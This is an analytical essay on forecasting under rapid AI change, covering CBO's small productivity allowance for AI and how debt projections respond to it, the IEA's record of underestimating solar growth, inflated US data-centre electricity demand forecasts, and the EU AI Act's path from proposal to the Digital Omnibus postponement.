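CBO builds its long-run forecast from potential output, the most that the economy can produce sustainably. As CBO (2025) explains, the estimate rests mainly on the labour force, the services of capital (buildings, machines, software) and total factor productivity, or TFP, which is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. In the textbook version of such a model, the growth rates combine like this:

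$$g_{\text{output}} = g_{\text{TFP}} + \alpha\, g_{\text{capital}} + (1-\alpha)\, g_{\text{labour}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is capital's share of income, often about a third. AI can enter twice, through spending on data centres (capital) and through better ways of working (TFP). The 0.1 points are an addition to TFP growth. They apply to the nonfarm business sector, about three-quarters of the economy, according to Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*

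Three-quarters of 0.1 percentage points a year adds up to about 0.75% after ten years. Higher productivity also encourages investment, which brings the total to roughly 1%. This matches CBO's estimate, reported in *Trump’s immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce* (Bove, 2026), that AI will make output 1% higher in 2036 than it would otherwise be. One per cent of the projected economy that year is about $470 billion.

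CBO expects the gain to come gradually, as more businesses adopt generative AI. By Bove's account it treats AI as an "offsetting factor" against a workforce that is barely growing, and lists AI's contribution among the key uncertainties in the forecast. The totals look ordinary. Swagel (2026), in *The Budget and Economic Outlook*, his testimony to the Senate as CBO's director, gives the growth of potential output per worker by period:

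| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1991–2001 | 2.0% |
| 2002–2007 | 1.4% |
| 2008–2025 | 1.3% |
| 2026–2030 (projected) | 1.6% |
| 2031–2036 (projected) | 1.4% |

CBO therefore expects a modest improvement, smaller than that of the 1990s, that partly fades in the 2030s. Someone who thinks AI will spread slowly and bring its benefits later would instead expect the improvement to grow over time.

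The White House expects growth of 3.0% a year, according to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), far above CBO's 1.8%. Lawder and Cowan, reporting for Reuters, describe AI productivity gains as central to the administration's case for lower interest rates. An administration that wants tax cuts and cheap borrowing benefits from a high growth forecast, so in this case it has a political reason to reject the assumption of gradual change. That is a reason to be glad that the official forecasters are cautious.

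### How much the debt would move

A lasting change of 0.1 percentage points in productivity growth changes total deficits over ten years by about $300 billion, according to CBO figures cited in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. CBO projects deficits of $24.4 trillion for 2027 to 2036, so the effect of AI's assumed 0.1-point contribution equals a little over 1% of the total.

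The table uses that figure and the effect on output to estimate federal debt in 2036. It scales both effects up in proportion, so the larger numbers are rough.

| AI's addition to annual productivity growth | Output in 2036, compared with CBO's projection | Deficits over ten years, compared with CBO's projection | Debt in 2036, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% lower | $0.3 trillion higher | 122% |
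| 0.1 points (CBO) | same | same | 120% |
| 0.6 points | 5% higher | $1.5 trillion lower | 111% |
| 1.1 points | 10% higher | $3 trillion lower | 103% |

If AI adds nothing to the economy, CBO's debt projection is too low by only two percentage points of GDP. Even if AI adds 11 times as much as CBO assumes, debt ends the decade at 101% of GDP, about where it is now.

Over 30 years the effect is larger. CBO projects debt of 175% of GDP in 2056, and Dynan and her co-authors estimate that an extra 0.5 points of TFP growth would lower it to 136%. Only two points of that 39-point reduction come from higher revenue. Seven come from existing debt shrinking relative to a larger economy, after allowing for higher interest rates. The remaining 30 come from spending growing more slowly than the economy. Once people retire, for example, their Social Security benefits rise with prices rather than wages.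 In the same estimate, the spending Congress votes on each year falls from 6.1% of GDP to 4.5%.

Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would let this happen, since most of these categories have shown no trend relative to GDP for decades. A calculation in CFR's *Can AI Help the U.S. ‘Grow’ Its Way Out of Debt?*, a discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations, shows how much this matters. If $d$ is debt as a share of GDP, $r$ the interest rate after inflation, $g$ the growth rate of the economy and $p$ the deficit before interest, then each year debt changes by about

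$$\Delta d \approx (r - g)\,d + p$$

In the CFR calculation, debt is about 100% of GDP, the real interest rate is 1.4% and the deficit before interest is 2.6% of GDP, so growth has to reach 4% to keep debt flat as a share of GDP. In the bottom row of the table, growth of under 3% is nearly enough. The results differ because the CFR calculation holds the deficit before interest at 2.6% of GDP as the economy grows, while the table relies on spending growing more slowly than the economy. Faster growth therefore improves the budget mainly if Congress doesn't spend the extra revenue.

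The Brookings Institution's estimates add costs that AI itself might bring. In *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) model a "once-in-a-generation" rise in productivity that cuts the annual deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2% by 2036. That is worth about $2.2 trillion in that year. They then identify five effects that could cancel more than half of the gain. Bove (2026), in *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, gives some of the sizes:

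- People live longer, so up to three million more people of retirement age draw benefits in 2036.
- Income shifts from wages to profits and capital gains, which the government taxes less.
- About six million fewer people work, so tax receipts fall and more people need support.
- Higher interest rates add about $60 billion to the cost of the debt by 2036.
- An arms race adds more than $350 billion to defence spending over the decade.

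The effects of interest and defence are small compared with a loss of more than $1 trillion in one year, so most of the loss has to come from longer lives, lost jobs and the shift away from wages. These are also the hardest effects to forecast, because no government has seen AI cause any of them on a national scale.

### What surveyed experts expect from rapid progress

In 2026 Ezra Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI's effects on the US economy. In the survey's "rapid progress" scenario, the economy grows by roughly 4% a year and labour force participation (the share of people aged 16 or over who are working or looking for work) falls to 55% by 2050.

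Growth of 4% a year doubles the economy in about 18 years, compared with 39 years at CBO's 1.8%. Growth that fast has a precedent, since Swagel's testimony puts the growth of potential output at 4.0% a year from 1950 to 1973. The fall in participation would be much more unusual. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that the rate will fall from 62.5% in 2025 to 61.9% in 2036 as the population ages, and at that pace it would still be about 61% in 2050.

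The 4% in Karger's scenario is what might follow if AI advances rapidly, while CBO's 1.8% has to allow for the chance that it doesn't, so the two figures are not rival predictions. The survey also shows that faster growth and fewer jobs could arrive together, a combination that CBO's projections don't include.

Economists at the Yale Budget Lab put predictions from a survey of this kind into a simple budget model. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports that debt levelled off as a share of the economy when productivity grew quickly without mass unemployment. The improvement was smaller when many people lost their jobs and the government supported them. Martha Gimbel, the lab's executive director, told Fortune (2026) that AI was unlikely to be a "free, infinite money tree".

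The debt ratio can be a poor guide to how well a country is coping, because it can improve even when many people permanently lose their jobs. In the most disruptive of Dynan's scenarios, TFP grows an extra percentage point a year, the participation rate falls by four points, unemployment rises by two points and all the extra income goes to wealthy owners of capital. Debt in 2056 is 49 percentage points of GDP lower than in CBO's projection. Douglas Elmendorf, one of Dynan's co-authors and a former director of CBO, told The Center Square, a news service, that this result holds only if Congress does nothing about the disruption. He neither expects nor recommends such inaction.

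### Capability and diffusion

The best argument for a low number is that a technology can improve much faster than people put it to use. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates advances in what AI can do from diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use. It argues that diffusion happens only as fast as people, organisations and laws change. Factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little for decades, until their owners rearranged buildings and production to suit the motors.

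Good test results can also fail to carry over to practice. One of their examples is a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Bove mentions another sepsis algorithm that was associated with a 17% relative fall in deaths, so the failure wasn't inherent in the technology. But people had to build that algorithm, test it with patients and persuade doctors to trust it. If most uses of AI need this kind of work, METR's time horizon could keep doubling while GDP hardly changed, and CBO's forecast would not be evidence that its economists misjudge exponential growth.

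Dynan and colleagues cite work by the economist Charles Jones showing that output per person has grown at a fairly stable rate for 150 years, even as electricity, cars and computers were introduced. CBO's projection of 1.1% annual TFP growth is therefore already based on a past that includes such inventions. AI may mostly supply the growth that earlier technologies no longer provide. If so, adding a large bonus for AI would be double counting.

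So far, Federal Reserve staff have found only small effects of AI on the economy as a whole. US labour productivity has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022, up from 1.3% between 2013 and 2019. Optimists credit AI, but CSIS thinks most of the rise occurred because firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and later let the number shrink, which raised output per hour without any new technology. CSIS tested this by comparing industries. The extent to which an industry had held on to surplus workers predicted whether it cut back on labour after 2022, while none of six measures of exposure to AI did, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. In the internet boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth itself rose to about 5% a year.

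That is good evidence against crediting AI with the productivity growth of 2022 to 2024. It is much weaker evidence about the decade to 2036, because the industry figures stop in 2024, when the best models could complete software tasks of less than an hour. CSIS also cites a San Francisco Federal Reserve measure of productivity, adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment, that grew by just 0.07% in the year to early 2026. This figure is more recent, but such measures vary widely from year to year.

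CSIS overstates the budget risk when it warns that misreading the productivity boom could add $2.2 trillion to borrowing over ten years (a different $2.2 trillion from the Brookings figure). Each error of 0.1 points a year in projected productivity growth adds $300 billion, so adding $2.2 trillion would take an error of about 0.7 points a year, seven times CBO's whole allowance for AI. CBO would make an error that large only if it had assumed that something like the recent 2.4% growth would last, but it projects growth of 1.4% to 1.6% in potential output per worker. The two measures of productivity differ slightly, but not by enough to account for the difference in growth rates.

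### Reasons to expect more than 0.1 points

AI companies' revenue shows that AI has spread quickly from a tiny base, but it doesn't measure how much more their customers produce. Revenue grew much faster in 2025 than the AI Digest forecasters expected, and this is the usual reply to sceptics, since companies don't normally multiply their spending on something useless. But the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of that year was only about 0.1% of US GDP, some of it came from abroad, and some of it paid for experiments that customers will abandon. Revenue also can't keep growing almost fivefold a year for long, because two more such years would take it to over 2% of GDP.

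The share of work that people already do with AI is more informative. By the end of 2025, AI assisted with about 5.7% of work, on the measure that the LEAP panel had tried to forecast. If it saves a fifth of the time on that work, the total saving is about 1.1% of all working time, roughly as large as the gain in output that CBO expects AI to have produced by 2036. The one-fifth is only an assumption, and people may spend the saved time on longer reports or longer breaks. But CBO's figure can be right only if AI use stops growing soon or most of the time it saves never turns into output.

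Software can also spread faster than electric motors did, because most office workers already have a computer and an internet connection. Elmendorf told The Center Square that he would assume a bigger boost than CBO has, but added that "I don't think anybody can know" the real number. CBO's figure of 0.1 points is probably too low, but the evidence from the economy so far doesn't support one several times as high with any confidence. CBO has to publish a single number, and could reasonably have chosen this one.

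### When one path isn't enough

Even a sound central estimate can be a poor basis for planning. CBO tries to place its projections in the middle of the range of likely outcomes. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI adds 0.1 points a year and a 20% chance that it adds a full point, which would be an enormous change. The middle outcome is 0.1 points, although the average is 0.28. If the chance of a full point rose to 40%, the middle outcome would still be 0.1, so CBO's projection could stay the same for years while the case for preparing became much stronger.

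CBO publishes ranges for its projections. Its slides give a two-thirds chance that GDP growth, before adjusting for inflation, will average between 2.7% and 5.1% a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. At the end of 2036, the economy would be about a third larger at the top of that range than at the bottom, though part of the difference would be higher prices. If inflation were 2%, growth of 4% after inflation would be above the range.

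In 2025, CBO also published eight variations on its long-term projections. In the one with an extra half-point of productivity growth, debt in 2055 was 113% of GDP, compared with 156% in the main projection. The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025), which reports these figures, calls this "little-noticed". For the ten years to 2036, CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* presents four scenarios, all chosen because they make deficits larger. That choice suits an agency whose main concern is debt, but it might exclude a scenario with faster growth and fewer jobs, which could make deficits smaller.

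A single baseline is hard to replace for scoring bills, because legislators need to compare them on the same terms. If CBO offered five baselines, each sponsor would pick the one that made their bill look cheapest, and the Senate's treatment of the 2017 tax cuts shows how readily they would do so. But a single baseline leaves out most of what matters for deciding what to prepare for. CBO could score a bill against the baseline and also estimate what it would cost if, say, 6% of workers lost their jobs. The second estimate would take staff time and be very uncertain, but it would help a committee judge whether a programme could cope with job losses on that scale.

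Elmendorf sees little sign that Congress is asking for this. He told The Center Square that Congress was "definitely behind" on AI's effects on taxes and spending, even as lawmakers debated AI safety and national security. He would start with job training and placement by reviving Trade Adjustment Assistance, which helped people who lost their jobs to foreign trade. The programme served about 107,000 workers in fiscal 2021 and lapsed the next year. He would open it to people who lose their jobs for any reason, because efforts to identify the cause of a layoff rarely succeed. Congress could pass such a programme without agreeing on how many jobs AI will eliminate, though it would still have to find the money if the number were large.

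## Electricity forecasts for solar power and data centres

Forecasts of solar power go back far enough to check now, whereas CBO's allowance for AI can't be checked until the 2030s. Governments, utilities and investors use the International Energy Agency's (IEA) annual World Energy Outlook when they decide what power stations and grids to build. For most of two decades, its main scenario showed solar installations levelling off, but they kept rising.

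### Two decades of flat lines

The key figure is the solar capacity the world adds each year, in gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor, though solar panels reach their rated output only in strong sunshine. If the world adds the same amount each year, total capacity grows linearly.

Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch researcher, charted actual solar additions against the IEA's projections since 2002. Actual additions curve steeply upwards, while the projections branch off almost horizontally. Koomey notes in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that the IEA raised its starting point each year to match the latest data but never seemed to adjust the projected trend from there.

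The table compares three editions with what happened. The 2010 figures come from pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*, and the 2018 projection comes from the magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

| Edition | What the IEA projected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 180 GW of solar in total by 2024 | The world reached 180 GW in January 2015 |
| 2018, main scenario | Additions fall to 90 GW a year by 2035 | Additions were 593 GW in 2024 |
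| 2022, most ambitious scenario | Additions peak at 657 GW a year in 2040 | Additions were 634 GW in 2025 |

The 2022 projection comes from a study by Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland, who examined every edition from 1993 to 2022. They write in pv magazine that the IEA projected total energy demand largely accurately but badly underestimated solar. (They advocate a fully renewable energy system, but this comparison doesn't depend on that.) The IEA was therefore better at projecting a quantity that changes slowly than one that changes quickly, much like the forecasters in the 2022 tournament.

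In 2017 the IEA and the International Renewable Energy Agency published a joint study showing that solar capacity had grown by an average of 43% a year for 26 years, doubling about every two years. The same study included an IEA scenario in which capacity rose from 228 GW in 2015 to 1,800 GW in 2050, or about 45 GW a year. Manufacturers could already make more than 75 GW of panels a year, so the scenario implied that about 40% of their factories would stand idle for decades. Global solar capacity passed 1,800 GW about 25 years earlier than in the scenario.

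### Scenarios and forecasts

The IEA replied, in a list of questions and answers for its *World Energy Outlook 2020*, that it never forecast solar power. Its main scenario, now called the Stated Policies Scenario, shows what would follow from the policies that governments have adopted or firmly planned. Governments then adopted stronger policies. China did so after 2007, and the extra demand helped lower the price of panels, which increased demand further.

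This explains part of the error, because an analyst who has to leave out future policies will project too little solar if governments keep adding support for it. But the IEA also publishes actual forecasts in a separate series of reports, and these have been too low as well. In 2021 it raised its forecast for wind and solar growth that year by more than 25% from the previous November's figure, according to Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021). Its forecast for 2022 rose by 30%. Few new policies could have had so large an effect in a few months.

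Companies that didn't have to assume fixed policies made similar mistakes. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 BloombergNEF, a clean energy research firm, expected between 124 and 157 GW of installations in 2021. By 2021 it had raised that forecast to between 160 and 209 GW. Wood Mackenzie, another research firm, expected annual installations to reach at most 120 to 125 GW through 2024, about a fifth of what the world installed in 2024.

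The 2022 edition's most ambitious scenario is even harder to reconcile with the IEA's reply. It started from the goal of net-zero emissions by 2050 and worked backwards, so existing policies didn't limit it. Yet solar additions in 2025 nearly reached the scenario's 2040 peak, even though the world was well off course for net zero. The IEA's modellers seem to have underestimated how fast the industry could grow, whatever governments did.

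Sven Teske, in the University of Technology Sydney's *IEA World Energy Outlook critical review 2000-2020*, blames the IEA's low solar forecasts on a consistent bias towards futures that disturb the fossil fuel industry as little as possible. Teske notes that the IEA also expected too much of nuclear power and carbon capture. Such a bias is possible, but it isn't needed to explain the solar forecasts, since BloombergNEF also guessed low without that motive. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament had no such motive either, and they also overestimated carbon capture.

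The simplest explanation is that the modellers, like most of the tournament forecasters, doubted that fast growth would last. They were slow to learn from their errors, perhaps because they called their results scenarios, so nobody had to check them against what happened.

The label matters less to the people who use the numbers. pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) quotes the agency calling the Outlook the "world's most authoritative source of energy-market analysis and projections". A grid planner who needs one figure for solar in 2035 will probably use the one from the main scenario, just as Congress uses CBO's baseline.

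### What the IEA changed

The 2020 edition was more optimistic. It called solar the "new king of electricity markets" and showed record installations every year after 2022. The next year, the IEA published a full net-zero scenario. In 2024 it added "sensitivities", variations on the main scenario that included faster growth in data centres (Carbon Brief, *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*, 2024).

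The 2025 edition brought back an older, more cautious scenario that counts only policies already in force. It held solar additions at about 540 GW a year, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* (2025). Evans (2026), in *IEA*, explains that the scenario in effect assumes governments everywhere abandon their announced plans. The main scenarios changed little in 2026 despite the disruption of oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, which the IEA calls the largest energy shock in history, though the agency added a separate case in which countries respond more strongly to the shock.

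Projected annual solar additions are flat again, at a much higher level. In *Predicting Solar*, Cremieux reads the 2026 edition's central scenario as the world adding about 600 GW a year until 2040, slightly less than in 2025. The agency's actual forecast is about 3,600 GW between 2026 and 2031, also 600 GW a year, according to Solarserver's *IEA erwartet Zubau der Photovoltaik bis 2031 um 3.600 Gigawatt* (2026). The distinction between scenario and forecast therefore makes little difference this time.

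This time a flat forecast may be close, at least at first. China connected 111 GW of solar in the first nine months of 2026, 54% less than a year earlier, because developers had rushed to finish projects in 2025 before a change in pricing. Cremieux estimates that the world will add about 515 GW in 2026, and the IEA expects 547 GW. Extending the past trend, as the IEA's record might seem to recommend, gives 772 GW. If Cremieux is right, that is about 50% too high and a much larger error than the IEA's.

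Solar growth must level off eventually, if only because a grid can use a limited amount of power at midday, but it is hard to predict when. Cremieux tried to estimate the ceiling on solar's share of electricity from the countries where solar was furthest along. The estimate was 6% with data up to 2015, 9% with data up to 2020 and 22% with today's data, and each time the leading country had already passed it. Even a forecaster who correctly expects growth to end can therefore make better forecasts by ignoring that limit for ten years.

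Other energy models have also underestimated the growth of renewables. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) finds that some scenarios in the database behind the latest major UN climate assessment have less renewable capacity in 2040 than the world has today.

### When data centres entered the forecasts

American electricity planners had much better reasons to expect flat demand. US electricity use had hardly grown for about two decades, as more efficient lights, appliances and factories offset a growing economy. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills had also written in *Forbes* that the digital economy could soon use half of the country's electricity, but a decade later data centres used about 2%. A utility that had built power stations to meet that forecast would have charged its customers for capacity they didn't need.

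The forecasts began to change in 2023, about a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Grid Strategies, a consulting firm, adds up the forecasts that US utilities and grid operators file with regulators. The table shows how much the utilities and operators expected peak demand, the highest demand of the year, to rise over the following five years. The figures for 2022 to 2024 come from Utility Dive (2024), and the latest comes from *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025).

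| Year of forecast | Expected five-year rise in US peak demand |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 23 GW |
| 2023 | 39 GW |
| 2024 | 67 GW (128 GW with utilities' later updates) |
| 2025 | 166 GW |

The forecast of US load growth doubled about every 13 months. In Latitude Media's *One US load growth estimate quadrupled in just two years* (2025), John Wilson of Grid Strategies remembers thinking that the 2023 figure was "huge". The 2025 figure is more than four times as large and equals about 20% of current peak demand. *Forecasting for Large Loads* (Wilson and Meyer, 2025) attributes roughly 55% of the expected increase to data centres, and notes that forecasters have little history to go on for such facilities.

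Planners revised their forecasts quickly, but it isn't clear that the new forecast is right. In 2022 they expected electricity use to grow by 0.58% a year, according to slides by Gramlich (2024). In 2025 they expected 5.7% a year. Growth in 2026 is close to 2%, according to the IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026), and the IEA expects about 2% a year until 2030, with data centres accounting for half of the increase. Over five years, growth of 2% a year adds 10% to demand, while 5.7% adds 32%. The 2022 forecast was too low, and the 2025 forecast will be far too high unless growth accelerates a great deal.

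### The projection for 2030

The IEA's World Energy Outlook of November 2026 projects that data centres worldwide will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from about 485 in 2025. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, and the world generated 32,402 terawatt-hours in 2025.) AI facilities account for about three-quarters of the increase. The projection comes from the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario, which the IEA says is not a forecast.

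Data centres' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, or about 70 terawatt-hours. Adding the same amount every year would bring it to about 840 terawatt-hours in 2030, while growth of 17% a year would bring it to about 1,060. The IEA's projection is much closer to the exponential figure.

The IEA's outlook could still be too low, because AI data centres are growing much faster than data centres as a whole. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the agency tracked 93 large AI data centres whose capacity grew tenfold in two years, to 17 GW. The IEA says it lowered its outlook because it expects shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment to persist. That assumption is sensible, but shortages can end. In 2021 a shortage of polysilicon, the raw material for most solar panels, was holding back the solar industry. Manufacturers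 built more plants, and annual installations more than tripled by 2024.

Extending the AI trend doesn't help a grid planner much either. Tenfold growth in two years means doubling about every seven months. If that continued for seven years, these data centres would need more than 50,000 GW, about five times the capacity of all the world's power stations. The trend has to slow well before then, and a planner has to guess when.

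### Waiting for a connection

Seven years is a realistic planning period for electricity. Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres, and Dominion Energy, the utility that serves it, said in 2024 that the biggest new ones might wait up to seven years for power. A developer can put up the building in two or three. A new high-voltage line usually takes four to eight years in wealthy countries, mostly because of permits and disputes over the route. New power stations also face long waits to connect to the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical US project completed in 2023 had applied for its connection nearly five years earlier, compared with less than two years for projects completed in 2008.

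More than 2,500 GW of projects worldwide, including solar farms, batteries and data centres, are waiting to connect to electricity grids, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report* (2026). The IEA estimates that annual grid spending has to rise by about half by 2030, from roughly $400 billion.

Better forecasts would have helped, since a utility that already expected the boom in 2020 could have ordered transformers and applied for permits before the queue formed. Few people expected it then. Forecasts have since caught up or overshot, but power lines still take as long to build. Most of the remaining delay comes from carrying out decisions. Part of it comes from conflicts of interest, since people who live along the route of a power line may object to it even if they judge AI correctly.

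### Building too much

The IEA found that planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than local grids can support at peak, and it expects that "not all this prospective capacity will be built". Britain's 140 proposed data centres would need 50 GW, about 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

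Many of these requests are duplicate or speculative. A developer who wants one data centre may apply to several utilities and build wherever power is available first. Others apply without a customer, hoping to sell a site that has a place in the queue. Both strategies are rational if applying is cheap and the wait is long, but they make the queue longer for everyone.

A planner who counts every request will therefore build too much. The Institute for Energy Research, which advocates free markets in energy, cites a Grid Strategies estimate that utilities may be overstating data-centre demand by as much as 40%. Utilities' forecasts imply about 90 GW of new demand from data centres by 2030, while outside analysts expect 60 to 65 GW. Even with the lower figures, the total increase in demand would still be around 140 GW, six times the 2022 forecast.

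The demand that does arrive might not last. The energy consultancy E3's *Load Growth Is Here to Stay, but Are Data Centers?* (2024) considers the possibility that forecasts are near the top of a "hype" cycle. More efficient chips and models could reduce the power needed for a given amount of AI work, although so far developers have used such savings to do more AI work. A data centre can close within a few years, but customers may pay for a power station or transmission line over 30 or 40 years.

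Regulated utilities usually recover the cost of approved investments from all their customers, with a profit on the capital. If a data centre never opens, households and other businesses cover its share of the cost. So a utility has a financial reason to believe a high forecast, and a developer loses little by encouraging one. In this case, conflicts of interest push institutions to respond too much.

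Forecasts of demand can raise customers' electricity costs before anything is built. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington DC, holds auctions to secure enough generating capacity for the demand it forecasts. The price for the year starting in June 2025 was about nine times the previous year's. Expected data centres were a major cause, though retiring power stations and changes to the auction rules also contributed.

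Making applicants risk their own money gives planners better information and protects other customers. In July 2025, Ohio's regulator approved a rule for the utility AEP Ohio under which new large data centres must, for up to 12 years, pay for at least 85% of the power they request, even if they use less. The utility's pending requests then fell from more than 30 GW to about 13 GW. Some of the developers who left may have had real projects they could build more cheaply in another state, so the drop isn't an exact measure of speculative requests. Either way, AEP Ohio no longer has to plan for the other 17 GW.

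## The EU AI Act from proposal to postponement

Utilities can revise a forecast every year, but a law usually stays the same until legislators agree to change it. The European Union's AI Act, which sets rules for companies that sell or use AI in any of the EU's 27 countries, entered into force 39 months after it was proposed. Its high-risk duties, the most demanding part of the law, were due to start applying in August 2026. Six days before they were due, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

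Three institutions make EU laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal. The elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where ministers from the 27 governments meet, each decide on their changes and then negotiate a common text. The table lists the Act's main dates alongside the time horizon of the best AI models available on each date. The time horizons come from METR and are rounded because METR has revised some of them.

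| Date | Step | Longest time horizon, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 10 seconds |
| December 2022 | The Council agrees its position, six days after ChatGPT's release | half a minute |
| December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach a deal | 5 to 10 minutes |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 10 to 20 minutes |
| February 2025 | The first bans apply | 40 minutes |
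| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 2 hours |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus | 5 hours |
| May 2026 | Parliament and Council agree on the Omnibus | 12 hours or more |
| December 2026 | The ban on "nudification" apps applies | 27 hours, on harder tasks |

The time horizon grew roughly 100-fold between the proposal and entry into force. In April 2021, OpenAI's GPT-3 could write a convincing paragraph but tended to become incoherent in longer texts. By the December 2023 deal, GPT-4 could pass many professional exams, and by the following summer the best models could fix small bugs in real software. When negotiators agreed on the Omnibus in May 2026, Anthropic had recently restricted the release of its Mythos model, warning that it could be a boon for hackers, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act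 rules* (2026).

### Sorting AI by its purpose

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) calls AI "a fast evolving family of technologies", and a summary on the European Parliament's website describes the proposed definition of AI as "future-proof". To make the law last, the Commission sorted AI by what people would use it for rather than by how it worked.

The proposal banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. It classed others as high-risk, including ranking job applicants, grading exams, assessing credit and keeping products like lifts and medical devices safe. Companies selling systems for these high-risk uses would have to manage risks, check their training data, keep records and make sure people could oversee the results. Chatbots would have to tell users they were machines. Most other AI would face no new duties.

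A system's category depended on its "intended purpose", the use its provider described in the instructions and advertising. The same software could therefore be high-risk in a recruitment package but carry no duties in a film recommender. EU product law has worked in much the same way for decades, and Tasos Stampelos of the browser maker Mozilla calls the Act "predominantly a product safety legislation" in NBC Los Angeles' *EU kicks off landmark AI law enforcement*. This approach suits products such as lifts, whose makers know what they will be used for.

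The developer of a large language model may not know how it will be used. In 2021 people were already using GPT-3 to write adverts, answer questions and draft code. An employer can ask such a model to rank job applicants even if its developer never offered it for that. Putting the legal duties on the employer would make it vouch for training data it has never seen, while putting them on the developer would make it prepare for every high-risk use at once. The Act's original design could have coped with AI that improved quickly at a fixed job, but it had trouble with a product that could do many different jobs.

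### Adding rules for general-purpose models

In November 2021 Slovenia, then holding the Council's rotating presidency, proposed leaving general-purpose AI systems out of the Act. Under the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), a general-purpose system would have no intended purpose, so selling one would trigger no duties. The draft's examples, listed in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), included speech recognition, translation and question answering. The exclusion was sensible for components like these, because a company that built speech recognition into a recruitment tool would still have had to meet the high-risk duties for the finished tool.

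France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed the plan within months. According to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), its draft of 13 May covered any general-purpose system that people might use for a high-risk purpose, and gave the system's provider some of the duties that apply to high-risk systems. ChatGPT came out six and a half months later, so the negotiators had seen the problem well before the public did.

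They had not solved it, though. The Council's final position, in December 2022, left the content of the duties to a later decision by the Commission and exempted providers that ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions. ChatGPT made this approach look inadequate. In June 2023 Parliament voted for specific duties on developers of "foundation models", its term for large models that others build on. That autumn, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed that companies regulate themselves, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Days before the final deal in December, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) still had some of the duties for open-source models in square brackets, meaning negotiators had not yet agreed on them.

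The final Act distinguishes models, such as GPT-4, from systems built on them, such as ChatGPT. *Recital 97*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives legal certainty as the reason. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act identifies mainly by the computing power used in training, also have to assess and reduce "systemic" risks.

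The dispute over general-purpose models probably delayed the AI Act by between a few months and a year, though it is hard to say exactly. Parliament and the Council were also fighting over police use of facial recognition until the last days of the talks, so they would not have finished quickly even without the dispute over models. The Act took 38 months from proposal to adoption, which is not unusually slow. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took 51 months without any surprise on the scale of ChatGPT, although the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, took only 22.

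The loss of clarity is easier to see. The member states had planned to supervise AI through national regulators, but a 2023 note from the Council of the EU explains that the model rules needed a central supervisor, the Commission's new AI Office. That left it unclear who should supervise a chatbot whose provider also made the underlying model. In April 2026, 20 months after the Act entered into force, the Council and Parliament were still arguing about this (Council of the EU, *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, 2026). The Council wanted only the AI Office to supervise such systems, while Parliament wanted national regulators to be able to step in if the office did nothing. The amendment (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) gives the job to the AI Office, with exceptions. A national regulator can ask the office to act, and the office has four months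 to reply.

### Why the high-risk duties moved

Much of the Act has started on time. The first bans took effect in February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose AI models followed that August. On 2 August 2026 the AI Office began enforcing the law, and chatbots had to start identifying themselves as AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

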